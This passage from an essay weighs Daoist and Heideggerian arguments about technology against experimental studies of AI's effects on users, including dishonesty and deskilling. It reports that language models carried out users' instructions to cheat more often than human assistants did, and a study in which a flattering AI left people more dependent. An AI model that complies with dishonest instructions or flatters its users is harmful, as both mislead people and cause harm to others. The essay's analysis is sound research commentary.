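Zhong nevertheless writes that the machine heart "undoubtedly" influenced the idea of enframing. He relies mainly on the scholar Reinhard May, who argued in 1989 that many of Heidegger's terms, including enframing, echo Martin Buber's German selection from the *Zhuangzi*. This evidence is weak, and the influence is a plausible guess. Zhong can quote Heidegger himself on the fish, the useless ground and the useless tree, so the link with uselessness is well documented, but he quotes nothing by Heidegger about the gardener. He also traces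 enframing to other sources, including Ernst Jünger's writings on the modern worker and Heidegger's own studies of Greek philosophy.

The gardener complains about a habit that anyone could acquire, whereas Zhong reports that Heidegger's private notebooks identified calculation with Jewishness. Zhong criticises this as too narrow an idea of Judaism. It is also an antisemitic stereotype, and it should make people wary of adopting Heidegger's whole attack on "calculative thinking".

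Zhong's own proposal doesn't depend on the influence. He argues that modern people cannot do without technology and should aim for a free relation to it, using it without becoming tied to it. Uselessness and the machine heart would then belong together in a paradox rather than exclude each other. He finds support in older commentaries. The Tang dynasty scholar Ma Zong objected that the gardener did not know where the machine heart came from, since nothing that moves among things lies outside the way. Wang Fuzhi, a seventeenth-century philosopher, called the machine heart a thief's heart, but he would let people use whichever they had, jars or well sweeps, and saw no need for anyone to be ashamed.

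This gives Zhong a respectable Chinese precedent for accepting machines. It is less useful for choosing among them, because if everything comes from the way, the worst uses of machines do too. Wang Fuzhi requires people to stay in harmony with heaven's virtue, but two people who disagreed about a device could both claim to be doing that.

### Biotechnology before AI

Li Hongwen, then a doctoral student at Peking University, used the same materials against biotechnology in *Dao, Technique and Nature* (2011). He argues that biotechnology forces living things to act against their nature: antibiotics treat the body as a battlefield and kill normal bacteria along with harmful ones, and embryo selection and artificial wombs override the natural course of reproduction. He quotes the *Zhuangzi*'s remark that a duck would suffer if someone lengthened its short legs, and a crane if someone shortened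 its long ones. He also draws on Heidegger's concept of enframing, in which soil must yield ore and ore must yield uranium.

Li's second charge is alienation, Karl Marx's term for the process by which people's own products gain power over them. Companies patent genes and sell improvements to life, while people come to depend on the results. Li uses the gardener's story here to show what technology does to the heart. He says the direct cause of both problems is that technique has separated from the dao, and he proposes to rejoin them by "guiding technique by the dao". This means harmony between the user and the tool, within the user's body and mind, among people, and with society and nature.

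Like Lu Jun, Li wants people to keep their tools, which is hard to reconcile with his claim that long use of machines inevitably spoils the heart. His standard of harmony also doesn't settle hard cases, such as insulin made with genetically altered bacteria. Making it interferes with the bacteria but restores a balance in the patient, and Li doesn't explain which should count for more. His most specific complaint, about companies that patent genes from poor countries, is persuasive without the *Zhuangzi*.

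The argument is general enough to apply easily to other technologies. A critic could replace genes with data and embryo selection with automated hiring, and keep the gardener, enframing and the call to reunite technique with the dao. The critic would still have to show that the new technology does the damage the argument describes.

### The philosopher who did not exist

In *Daoism, Heidegger, and AI*, Capra (2026), who teaches philosophy in Wuhan, applies Daoism and Heidegger to the book *Hypnocracy*. The Italian publisher Tlon released it in January 2025 under the name Jianwei Xun, supposedly an unknown Chinese philosopher. The book argued that power now works by multiplying stories until people have no fixed point left, rather than by suppressing the truth. It sold very well and journalists wanted to interview Xun, but he did not exist. Andrea Colamedici, the head of Tlon, had led a group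 that produced the text with AI, and had planned the deception to demonstrate the book's thesis. Some critics called it a fraud and others a brilliant experiment.

Capra treats the case as an example of alienation, which he distinguishes from coercion. Coercion comes from outside and its victims usually notice it, whereas alienation grows out of people's own free choices as they get used to something and forget the alternatives. A person who always relies on translation software, for instance, may never exercise the judgement that learning a language requires. Capra connects this forgetting with enframing and with the gardener's "scheming minds". He also retells a story in which Zhuangzi aims a crossbow at a magpie that is hunting a mantis, which is itself hunting a cicada. Each is so intent on its target that it forgets its own danger, and a park keeper catches Zhuangzi.

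He concludes that technology alone cannot alienate people from their freedom. They become alienated when they care too narrowly about getting results, and they can recover by using the same tools more attentively and with less focus on a goal. Capra also thinks AI has ended the human monopoly on creative writing. He argues that AI reproduces the creative process itself, whereas printing copied finished texts and left the author in place. But he expects writers to redefine literature, as painters redefined painting after photography.

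Capra overstates the novelty of *Hypnocracy* when he says that mechanical reproduction had never touched literature in this way before. A book of computer-generated prose, *The Policeman's Beard Is Half Constructed*, appeared in 1984 under the name of the program, Racter. Tlon instead published *Hypnocracy* under the name of a man it had invented. People planned *Hypnocracy* and worked on the text, so we can learn at least as much from the case about hidden collaboration as about machines replacing authors.

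Capra's main Daoist argument about artificial writing comes from the *Liezi*, a third Daoist classic. In the story, a craftsman shows King Mu a performing automaton, which winks at the royal concubines. The furious king orders an execution, so the craftsman takes the automaton apart to show that it is only leather, wood, glue and paint. The king is delighted. Capra infers that the line between natural and artificial depends on one's point of view, since computers are also made of natural materials. He compares the outrage over *Hypnocracy* with the king's anger.

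But the king stopped being angry when he learned that the performer was a machine, whereas many of Xun's readers were happy until they found out he was not a man and felt deceived. Telling them that silicon is natural would not have answered that complaint. *Ziran* also does not depend on what a thing is made of, because by that standard a bomb would be as natural as a tree.

Capra also wavers over whether *Hypnocracy* is a good example of his remedy. He first describes it as a book meant to make readers more critical, though its makers had not been critical in producing it. Later he calls it a creative case of releasement. The first description seems more accurate, because Colamedici's group chose the experiment's purpose in advance, and non-action avoids acting toward a predetermined goal. The deception may have taught readers to be more careful, but the method was still calculating.

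Capra's conclusions depend little on Daoism. Heidegger's idea of a free relation to technology supports the claim that people's attitude matters more than the device, and the forecast about literature rests on the history of painting and film. The gardener would reject the first conclusion, since he thinks the device produces the attitude. Daoism contributes more through chapter 80 of the *Daodejing*, which Capra mentions only briefly. It describes a small state whose people have boats, carts and weapons but don't use them. A publisher who followed their example could own a capable language model, know how to use it, and still ask a person to write the book.

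## Lu Jun's four principles for AI from the Zhuangzi

In December 2025 Lu Jun, a doctoral student at Sichuan University who specialises in Daoism, proposed guiding AI by the dao, as Li Hongwen had wanted to do with biotechnology. Lu Jun complains that most earlier studies of Zhuangzi and technology stop at philosophical reflection and don't recommend any action. Lu Jun's article therefore ends with practical measures, which makes it easier to test than most writing of this kind.

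### The tree and the goose

Lu Jun's central phrase, *wu wu er bu wu yu wu*, comes from chapter 20 of the *Zhuangzi*. It uses the word *wu*, "thing", four times, twice as a verb, so a literal translation would be "to thing things and not be thinged by things". Legge translates it as "he treats things as things, and is not a thing to them". The usual modern paraphrase is mastering things without being mastered by them.

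In the story, Zhuangzi sees a huge tree that a woodcutter won't cut down because its timber is useless. He tells his disciples that its uselessness will let it live out its years. He then stays with an old friend, who orders a goose for dinner. The servant asks which of two geese to kill, and the host chooses the one that can't cackle. The next day the disciples point out that the tree lived because it was useless and the goose died for the same reason, and they ask Zhuangzi whether he would rather be useful or useless.

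Zhuangzi laughs and says he might take a position between useful and useless, but this wouldn't keep him out of trouble either. The person who escapes trouble rests in the way, ignores praise and blame, is sometimes a dragon and sometimes a snake, and changes with the times without sticking to any one thing. The phrase about things comes at the end of this description.

The tree and the goose in the story are in danger of being used by somebody else, as timber and food, not of relying too much on a tool. Lu Jun uses the phrase to warn that people who build AI to serve them may end up serving it. This is a fair extension, but "mastering" suggests tight control, and chapter 20 offers little support for that. In the next story, an officer tells an unhappy marquis that whoever owns people has troubles and whoever is owned by them has sorrows, so the sage king Yao avoided both. By the same reasoning,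 keeping AI under tight control would be a burden too.

### Three losses

Lu Jun thinks AI is eroding what makes someone a subject, a person who judges, experiences and takes responsibility. The *Zhuangzi* warns against losing oneself in things, and Lu Jun updates this to losing oneself in algorithms.

One loss is the power to say what matters. Lu Jun fears that people will be reduced to explanatory footnotes to the system. A social media platform infers a user's interests from past behaviour and keeps showing her more of the same, which narrows her view of the world. Because the platform controls what millions of people see, it can also influence elections. Credit scoring and automated hiring can carry old discrimination into new decisions while looking objective, and the people they reject get no chance to contest the decision.

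Lu Jun also argues that technology impoverishes bodily experience. Wearable devices and smart homes turn ordinary life into data for someone to monitor and optimise, and virtual reality gives the senses standardised experiences. On this view, a runner who checks her watch to find out whether she is tired would once have known directly.

The remaining loss is that of clear responsibility. Lu Jun gives the examples of a self-driving car that must choose whom to endanger in an accident, and a doctor who must decide whether to follow a diagnostic system or her own judgement. If the system is wrong, the blame could fall on the developer, the user or, absurdly, the algorithm. Lu Jun calls this a vacuum where a responsible subject should be.

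The gardener worried about what a device does to the person who uses it, so his argument fits the runner well but the rejected loan applicant badly. The bank uses the machine, and the applicant's own heart may still be simple. She is more like the goose. The host sorted his geese by whether they could cackle, and the goose had no say in that criterion. Lu Jun doesn't make this comparison, though it would connect the central phrase to the diagnosis better than the machine heart does.

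Chapter 20 is less helpful on responsibility. In it, an officer tells a marquis that a man crossing a river won't get angry if an empty boat bumps into his, but if somebody is in the boat he will shout, and by the third shout he will be swearing. The officer advises the marquis to become like the empty boat, so that nobody can harm him. A bank that lets an algorithm refuse loans is in a similar position to the empty boat, and gets much the same protection from angry customers. Lu Jun wants a person to be responsible, which is the better view of banks but doesn't come from the story.

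### Naturalness, equality and uselessness

Lu Jun answers the losses with four principles: follow naturalness, govern by non-action, treat things as equal, and value the useless.

Lu Jun calls "the way follows naturalness" a core proposition of Zhuangzi's thought, although the line is from chapter 25 of the *Daodejing*. Lu takes it to mean that AI should extend human abilities and support people's judgement and emotional ties without replacing them. A medical system should strengthen trust between doctor and patient, and a farming system should prioritise its effects on the ecosystem. Lu's concrete measures are green AI and energy-saving algorithms.

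These measures depend on the modern use of *ziran* for the natural world. The medical example is closer to the classical meaning, since a doctor who hurries a frightened patient through a machine's questions is forcing something. It is also strange to cite the gardener in support of energy-saving algorithms, because they deliver the same result for less effort, which was Zigong's whole argument for the well-sweep. An argument from naturalness also need not call for better AI. Noema's *Applying Ancient Chinese Philosophy To Artificial Intelligence* starts from respect for natural ways of life and concludes that AI should be guided and "sometimes suppressed".

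Lu Jun derives fairness from the equality of things. Under this principle, developers should look for bias in their data, make decisions open to inspection, and ensure that people of every background benefit. Lu proposes algorithm audits and machine-learning methods designed to reduce discrimination. But an auditor needs a standard of fairness. Suppose a bank approves 60 per cent of applicants from one district and 40 per cent from another, and borrowers from both districts repay equally often. An auditor who looks for equal approval rates will object, but one who looks for equal repayment rates among borrowers won't.

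The equality of things can't settle this disagreement. Valmisa (2024), in *The Philosophy of the Zhuangzi*, reads the Zhuangzi as teaching that no single standard can be universal or final. Valmisa also finds it full of outcasts whom ordinary standards misjudge. The auditors could learn some modesty from this and might ask whom their categories leave out, but they would still have to choose a standard. Lu Jun's conclusion also describes the ideal civilisation as a circle with human dignity and value at its centre, which is hard to derive from the idea that no standpoint is privileged.

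Lu Jun's principle of valuing the useless is meant to extend AI beyond efficiency into the arts, philosophy, education and mental health, but comforting a depressed person is useful. Valmisa explains uselessness as a lack of value to *other people*, which lets twisted trees and disabled people live out their years because nobody can exploit them. Applied to AI, this might mean keeping it out of some parts of life, such as diaries or an hour of the school day. Lu Jun instead proposes bringing AI into areas such as poetry and counselling. The Zhuangzi also tells of a goose that was killed because it couldn't cackle, so being useless doesn't always keep one safe.

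### Non-action as a machine that corrects itself

Lu Jun defines non-action as governing in line with a thing's own nature, without excessive interference. Applied to AI, this means a system that monitors itself, estimates risks and corrects its own behaviour. Engineers would build ethical rules into it, including safety limits and standards of fairness and transparency. Lu Jun writes that examples show such a system can keep serving human welfare and public order without real-time human supervision, but doesn't name any.

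This assumes successful alignment, which means making AI systems pursue what people intend or value, and nobody yet has a dependable method for that. Self-monitoring can also miss errors. A hiring system that has learned from a company's old records to discriminate may check its decisions against the same records and find nothing wrong.

The principle is also hard to reconcile with the rest of the article. Lu Jun recommends handing some of the supervision to algorithms, but elsewhere blames the vacuum of responsibility on people who hand decisions to them. Lu Jun also wants binding laws, several layers of supervision, and strict assessment of high-risk systems before and after release, so that their use always stays under control.

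The best reply is that the principle removes only real-time supervision. Regulators can test a self-driving car before it goes on sale and investigate after a crash, but nobody can supervise the half-second in which it brakes, so the car has to correct itself. A bank employee, however, has days to review a loan refusal, so leaving her out is a choice. Lu Jun doesn't limit self-supervision by machines to cases where people can't act in time. The principle would be much easier to accept with that limit.

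Lu Jun's principles also raise a problem about who should practise non-action. *The Way of Heaven*, chapter 13 of the Zhuangzi (Chinese Text Project), says that non-action suits rulers, and that when they practise it, those in charge of tasks bear the responsibility. Lu Jun assigns non-action to the machine, which does the task but cannot answer for it. An arrangement closer to chapter 13 would have a ministry that doesn't dictate how engineers write their code, and a named person who answers for each system. This would also partly fill the responsibility vacuum.

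Valmisa describes non-action as action free of ready-made judgements of right and wrong. She cites chapter 7, which compares a ruler who governs by regulations and standards to a mosquito trying to carry a mountain. Her account creates a dilemma for Lu Jun, because an AI system with built-in ethical rules has many ready-made judgements. If engineers removed them and let the system adapt freely to circumstances, it would be closer to non-action, but leaving it unsupervised would be reckless.

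Transparency also fits badly with non-action. A speech in chapter 12 of the Zhuangzi (*Heaven and Earth* in the Chinese Text Project) praises a sage ruler who stirs people's hearts so that they improve as if by their own nature, without knowing why. The same words would describe a successful recommendation algorithm well. Lu Jun has good reasons to want people to know what is influencing them, but they are not reasons for non-action.

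### Whether the gardener would accept a better machine

Lu Jun wants people to build AI and improve it, whereas others take the gardener's refusal as the lesson. An excerpt from the book *Machine Decision Is Not Final* (Big Think, 2025) presents the *Zhuangzi* as advising people on the righteous path to leave clever machines alone. This is correct about the gardener, since nothing in his speech suggests that a fairer well sweep, or one that used less wood, would change his mind.

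Lu Jun could find much better support in chapter 14, which the article doesn't cite. In the Chinese Text Project's *The Revolution of Heaven*, a music master named Jin speaks approvingly of the well-sweep, the same device the gardener was ashamed to use. It bends down when someone pulls the rope and comes up when he lets go. The man pulls it and it "does not pull the man", so it gives no offence either way. A person can use this machine without being mastered by it, which is very close to treating things as things without being a thing to them.

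Jin uses the sweep to illustrate how rules should give way to circumstances. He is criticising Confucius for trying to revive the customs of an earlier age, which he compares to pushing a boat across dry land. Although technology isn't his subject, he takes it for granted that the device is harmless, and his argument is a problem for anyone who prefers old methods because they are old. Chapter 20 also has an example of substantial metalwork completed without forcing anyone. An official raises the money for a set of bells by letting people contribute or refuse as they please, and the bells are finished in three months.

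So the Zhuangzi as a whole permits Lu Jun's step, even though the gardener doesn't. But chapter 14 permits it only for machines like Jin's sweep, which does nothing until someone pulls the rope. On Lu Jun's own account, a recommendation algorithm pulls its user, and an AI system that corrects itself without supervision keeps operating when nobody is directing it. The passage that best supports Lu Jun's tolerance of machines therefore also counts against the article's version of non-action.

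Perhaps the best defence of Lu Jun, which doesn't depend on any quotation, is that some people can't refuse a machine themselves. The gardener could refuse the well-sweep because it was his garden, but a loan applicant can't refuse the bank's scoring model, and an unconscious patient can't refuse the hospital's diagnostic system. Someone else has to improve the machine or forbid it for them. Lu Jun makes a reasonable case for improving it, but names no system that people should decline to build, though an admirer of the gardener might have expected at least one.

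### What the Zhuangzi adds to the list

Lu Jun wants developers to build in fairness, justice, transparency, explainability, responsibility and a focus on people. Someone who had never read the *Zhuangzi* could have written the same list. Lu comes close to admitting this by proposing to borrow institutional rules, transparency and accountability from the West, and to add Eastern ideals of harmony, spiritual transcendence and preventing trouble before it starts. It is hard to see how these ideals would change an audit, since engineers would check a credit model for bias in the same way if their instructions didn't mention Zhuangzi.

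The overlap isn't necessarily a fault, because people can support the same rule for different reasons. A reader who grew up with the classics may care more about an audit once she connects it with the equality of things. The *Zhuangzi* would then be useful for persuading people, though not for deciding what the rules should be.

The stronger defence is that the central phrase covers something the list leaves out. Suppose a regulator finds a video app fair, transparent, energy-efficient and fully accountable, but one of its users still can't get through dinner without opening it. The app has mastered her despite passing every test. Lu Jun's article gives a reason to regard this as a failure, because it covers the user's freedom as well as the system's conduct.

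Lu Jun's remedy for people like the woman at dinner is education in critical thinking, so that they understand what technology is for, recognise its risks and keep their own creativity alive. Lu argues partly that human creativity has a special place because AI still lacks abstract reasoning about concepts. That reason no longer holds, because AI systems have now proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for generations. But the woman's wish to have her attention back doesn't depend on AI's limits. A regulator could apply the phrase from chapter 20 by asking a sample of the app's users to go without the app for a week and counting how many managed.

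## Whether using AI changes its users: the experiments

The gardener's claim that machines give people a scheming heart is partly psychological, so researchers can test some of it. Applied to AI, the claim predicts that users will become more calculating or less honest, and that they will lose abilities they no longer exercise. The prediction about skill fits the gardener's claim less closely, since he never says a well-sweep would make him worse at carrying water. It is closer to the attack on tools in chapter 10 of the *Zhuangzi* and to Lu Jun's worries about dependence.

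An average effect in either case would be evidence only of a tendency, and a single harmless way of using the tool would refute the gardener's "must".

### Asking a machine to cheat

*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) reports 13 experiments on whether people cheat more when a machine does it for them. Most used a standard test of honesty, in which participants watched ten die rolls on a screen and reported each result, earning as many cents as the number they reported. Everyone saw the same rolls, which added up to 35, so an honest participant earned 35 cents and one who reported ten sixes earned 60.

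The researchers randomly assigned 597 Americans to four groups. In the group that reported the rolls in person, about 95 per cent were honest. The other three groups left the reporting to a simple program. One group wrote a rule for each number on the die, and about 75 per cent of them asked for honest reports. Another chose a set of example reports for the program to learn from, and about half chose the honest set. The last group turned a dial that ran from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit", and only about 15 per cent set it to full accuracy. In a second study of 801 people, those in the machine groups could choose whether to delegate. About half did, and their honesty rates were much the same as in the first study.

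Köbis and colleagues attribute this to how easily people can avoid stating the lie. Someone who writes "if the die shows two, report six" has to spell it out, while someone who turns a dial towards profit leaves the details to the program. The dial figure slightly overstates the cheating because six of the seven settings counted as cheating, but the pattern also held when the researchers compared the size of the reports. The 95 per cent is also unusually high. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) cites an earlier review that found cheating rates of about 50 per cent in common experiments of this kind. People tend to be more honest when the rolls are shown on a screen, so the drop might be smaller in a more private version.

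Participants were randomly assigned a way of instructing the program, so the experiment shows that the interface caused the difference. It doesn't show that anybody became a less honest person, because there was no later die-roll test to see whether participants had picked up the habit. The dial seems to have given people who already wanted another 25 cents a comfortable way to get it. This fits better with the reading that relying on machines is a sign of a scheming heart than with the reading that machines produce one.

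Another study casts doubt on whether machines are the problem. Köbis and colleagues asked 390 people to write instructions in ordinary language, both for a human assistant and for a language model. About a quarter of the instructions asked for cheating, and there was no evidence that people asked the model to cheat more than the human. In a similar game about tax, where the tax went to the Red Cross, people intended the machine to declare 82.9 per cent of their income and the human 85.0 per cent, a real but small difference. If human assistants bring out nearly as much dishonesty as AI does, the gardener has almost as much reason to be wary of servants as of well-sweeps.

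Human assistants carried out only about 25 to 40 per cent of the instructions to cheat fully, although refusing cost them money, while four language models carried out about 60 per cent in the tax game and 95 per cent in the die game. Newer models have since replaced all four, and the four complied much less often when the user's instructions ended with an explicit ban on the particular lie. Still, AI could increase the amount of cheating without changing anyone's heart. Afterwards 74 per cent of the participants said they would rather do the task themselves in future, including most of those who had cheated.

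Other studies come somewhat closer to character. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people discussed a personal problem with an AI system. A flattering version left them less inclined to act for other people's good, and more dependent on the AI, than a version that politely told them they were in the wrong. The experiment compares two designs, so it can't show what AI does to people in general. *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions* (2025), which combines many earlier experiments, found that people share less with machine partners than with human ones. But someone who shares little with a machine may still be generous to other people.

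Kırcaburun and Özdemir (2026), in *Moral Disengagement and Unethical Generative AI Use as the Chain Mediators*, surveyed 491 adults and linked manipulative and callous personality traits to excuses for bad conduct, unethical uses of AI and addictive use of it. A survey can't establish which came first, but in their model personality leads to AI use, whereas the Zhuangzi's gardener says that using machines changes the person.

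### Endoscopists with and without AI

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues studied how doctors perform without such software after it has been introduced. They compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before and the three months after its introduction. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, 19 experienced endoscopists found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 procedures before, and in 22.4 per cent of 648 procedures after. If the patients in the two periods were alike, the doctors missed adenomas in about six more patients out of every hundred after the introduction than before.

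This is probably the most disturbing result on skill, because it concerns experienced professionals and real patients. But nobody assigned doctors or patients at random, so the season, the mix of cases or an existing trend could explain part of the drop. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), warned against concluding that AI alone had caused the drop.

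A Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had the AI software, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. They measured the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. Among experienced doctors, the share did not change significantly: it was 28.3 per cent before, 26.7 with the software and 27.2 afterwards. Among less experienced doctors, it rose from 31.9 per cent to 39.5 with the software and fell to 36.3 without it. After adjusting for differences between patients, the researchers found no lasting gain or loss.

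Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other patients when they did their unassisted procedures, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. The loss may therefore be real but fade once doctors stop using AI. It would still matter to a hospital that buys the software and plans to keep using it. The Norwegian result also has weaknesses. Three of the less experienced doctors did 25 procedures or fewer in the last phase, and the group had many more months of practice by then, which could have hidden some damage.

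There are also hints of benefit. Pedersen and colleagues describe a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which unassisted detection did not decline and the best detectors improved faster, though practice could again explain this. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that doctors who had trained with AI performed better in later colonoscopies than those who had trained without it. The study was retrospective and included only six endoscopists, so a couple of gifted trainees could account for the result.

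### Learning from a machine that knows the answer

A student is more vulnerable than an experienced doctor because the student hasn't yet learned the skill that the tool replaces. Bastani and colleagues tested the effect on high-school students in Turkey, who practised mathematics with or without GPT-4 and then sat an exam without it. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) reports their main finding, that students with unrestricted access did 48 per cent better in practice but 17 per cent worse in the exam than students who had no AI.

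Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, found something similar in adults after only 10 to 15 minutes. They ran three randomised online experiments with 1,222 people. In the largest, participants worked through fraction problems, and some had a sidebar assistant that already had the solutions. The researchers removed the assistant without warning before the last three problems. People who had used it solved 71 per cent of these, against 77 per cent for the rest. In a reading test the figures were 76 and 89 per cent. An earlier fractions experiment found a wider gap, 57 against 74 per cent, but its rules for excluding people may have left more weak participants in the AI group.

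Liu and colleagues also counted how often people gave up, which is perhaps the closest anyone has come to measuring a machine heart. In the reading test, former AI users skipped 8 per cent of the final questions, while the others skipped 1 per cent. In the largest experiment, the difference was too small to rule out chance. Pay didn't depend on the answers, so answering a question earned people nothing extra. The researchers suggest that getting answers from an assistant in seconds changes people's sense of how long a task should take, which makes working alone feel harder. Zigong weighed effort against results in the same way when he recommended the well-sweep. But the experiments didn't test the researchers' explanation, and some participants may simply have been annoyed to lose their assistant. The final questions also came immediately after people lost the assistant, so nobody knows whether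 the effect lasted even a few hours.

Professionals who are learning something new show a similar loss. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) had 52 programmers complete two tasks with an unfamiliar code library, half of them with an AI assistant. On a 27-point quiz taken afterwards without AI, those who had used the assistant scored about 4 points lower. They also hadn't finished the tasks significantly faster. The widest gap was on questions about finding errors, probably because the programmers without AI had made more errors and had to fix them.

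Evidence over longer periods is mostly correlational. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* covers eleven quarters of activity on a commercial mathematics platform after ChatGPT appeared, and reports less study time and less knowledge. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) follows 10,419 competitive programmers from 2018 to 2025. Signs of AI use were associated with slower improvement among ordinary users, but not among those linked to elite competitions. AI need not be the cause, because a programmer who is losing interest may both improve more slowly and rely on AI. The same limitation applies to the surveys Shen and Tamkin cite, in which frequent AI users think less critically or report making less effort.

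*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) explains why it is hard to settle whether using AI changes its users. Experiments can measure whether people learn, but only on a small scale. Records of everyday AI use cover huge numbers of people but don't show what they have learned. The paper does not claim that AI has already eroded learning across society.

Several trials have found no harm, or a benefit. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026) gave 1,174 adults in Argentina a business problem and gave some of them an AI assistant. The assistant raised scores a great deal, especially among people with less education. In a follow-up without AI, those who had used it did no worse than the others, and the less educated kept a small part of their gain. The follow-up asked about the problem they had just worked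 on, so it tested their understanding of that case rather than their general business ability.

Tutoring gives the most favourable results. In *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026), British pupils who revised science with an AI tutor scored 0.33 standard deviations higher than pupils who revised as usual, enough to move an average pupil to about the 63rd percentile. However, nearly a third of the pupils never took the final test, and more dropped out of the usual-revision group than the AI group. *StudentBench* (2026) found that AI and human tutors produced equivalent gains on the GRE, an American test for graduate admissions. In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), a trial of 165 pupils by Google and the education company Eedi, pupils who had help from Google's model solved 66.2 per cent of new problems, against 60.7 per cent for those with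 human tutors alone. Google has an interest in that result, which is one reason to want a larger, independent trial.

### Hints, answers and the gardener's "must"

Another group in the Turkish trial used GPT-4 with instructions informed by teachers. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) reports that these students scored 0.01 standard deviations below the students without AI, while students who used the same model without restrictions scored 0.19 below. *On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring for Business Education* (2026) discusses this trial alongside a physics trial in which a carefully designed AI tutor taught undergraduates more than an active-learning class did. It concludes that no general claim that AI tutoring helps or harms is justified.

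In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 computer science students build a small web game. Half used an agent that edited their code, and half used a chatbot that gave only short, generic examples. Students with the agent built a better game faster but understood their own code much less well. The tools were assigned at random, so the difference in their design caused these results. There was no group without AI, so the study can't show whether the chatbot also did harm.

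How people use a tool also seems to matter. Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of their programmers and sorted the AI users into six patterns, with average quiz scores from 24 to 86 per cent. People who had the AI write everything averaged 39 per cent. Two who had it write the code and then questioned it until they understood averaged 86. In the largest of Liu and colleagues' experiments, participants who mostly asked for answers solved 65 per cent of the final problems, while those who asked for hints solved 76 per cent, about the same as people who never had the assistant. These comparisons are weaker evidence than the comparisons between designs, because participants chose how to use the AI, and a curious person may both ask better questions and learn more.

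The gardener could fairly answer some of these results by pointing out that a tutor that gives hints leaves the student to do the work. If the harm disappears only when the machine stops saving labour, he was right about labour-saving machines. But the Argentine assistant did save labour, since it could write much of the answer, and its users were no worse off afterwards. Those who both used it heavily and worked hard themselves did best in the follow-up. So the gardener's claim that such machines must harm their users is false for skill, at least over an afternoon.

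The tendency is harder to dismiss. In the largest experiment by Liu and colleagues, 61 per cent of people with an assistant said they had used it mainly to get answers. Balepur and colleagues' students preferred the agent even though they reported understanding less with it. A teacher who hands out an unrestricted chatbot and hopes that her pupils will ask only for hints is therefore relying on a habit that only a minority of users have. She would do better to choose a tool that gives hints by default. The gardener in the Zhuangzi had no such choice between designs, because he was offered only one device.

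### Purity and a settled spirit

The gardener might not care about any of these losses. He could forget how to add fractions and still have a pure heart, and an endoscopist who never missed an adenoma could still be restless and scheming for promotion. He fears that a person's purity will be incomplete and his spirit unsettled, and none of these researchers measured either.

Some of the experiments measured feelings. Köbis and colleagues collected many measures of moral emotion and found no clear pattern. Shen and Tamkin's programmers enjoyed the task with or without AI. In *Exploring the Effects of Generative AI Assistance on Writing Self-efficacy* (2026), Song, Kim and colleagues ran a small pilot with Korean students, whose confidence in their writing grew when AI helped with ideas and fell when it helped with sentences. In *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026), software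 engineers rated many of the activities and experiences around writing code as less present when they worked with AI, but rated writing and fixing the code itself about the same.

The gardener's settled spirit is different from confidence or enjoyment, and a questionnaire may be a poor way to measure it. A person who has grown used to weighing every effort against its result might feel calm about it and say so, while her friends would be more likely to notice the change. A trial closer to the gardener's question would give some people an AI assistant and keep it from others for several years, then ask those close to them whether the participants had started to keep count of favours.

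## Cook Ding and the intelligent knife

Cook Ding, a butcher at a ruler's court, is the other famous man with a tool in the *Zhuangzi*, besides the gardener. Lu Jun recommends him as a model for people who want to use technology without serving it. In August 2026 two Chinese philosophers asked what would happen to him if a machine carved better than he did.

### Nineteen years with one knife

In chapter 3, Ding cuts up an ox for Lord Wenhui. His hands, shoulders, feet and knees move in time with the blade, as if performing a ritual dance. When the lord admires his skill, Ding puts down the knife and replies that what he loves is the dao, which is "a step beyond skill" in Eno's translation.

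Cook Ding says that when he started, he saw a whole carcass in front of him. After three years he no longer did, and now he meets the ox with his spirit instead of his eyes. He guides the blade through hollows that are already there, so it never touches a tendon, let alone a big bone. An ordinary cook hacks and needs a new knife every month, and a good cook slices and needs a new one every year. Ding has carved thousands of oxen with the same knife for nineteen years, and it is still as sharp as if it had just left the grindstone. He explains that the joints have gaps and the edge of the blade has no thickness, so there is plenty of room. At a tangled knot he slows down, looks carefully and moves the knife very slightly until the carcass falls apart. Then he stands there looking pleased, wipes the knife and puts it away. Lord Wenhui says that Ding's words have taught him how to nurture life.

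Ding is useful for explaining non-action because he is plainly doing something. Slingerland (2000) argues in *Effortless Action* that *wuwei* describes the actor's state of mind, however much he is doing. A person in this state acts in a way that fits the situation, without long deliberation or inner struggle. He still concentrates and can stop to consider, as Ding does at the knots. In *Trying Not to Try*, an essay for the magazine Nautilus, Slingerland reads the knife as a metaphor for a life, in which people who move through the openings avoid the difficulties that would wear them out.

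The word *wuwei* doesn't occur in the story, however. In *Wuwei (無為)*, an online discussion among scholars, Chris Fraser gives this as a reason to suspect that the *Zhuangzi*'s stories about skill are not about *wuwei*. He thinks the term may mean responding to things rather than imposing one's intentions on them, and allows that some skilled work could be a good example of this. Ding fits this meaning better than he fits the idea of effortlessness, because he follows the ox's structure even where the work is hard. He has decided in advance to cut up the ox, but he doesn't force it apart.

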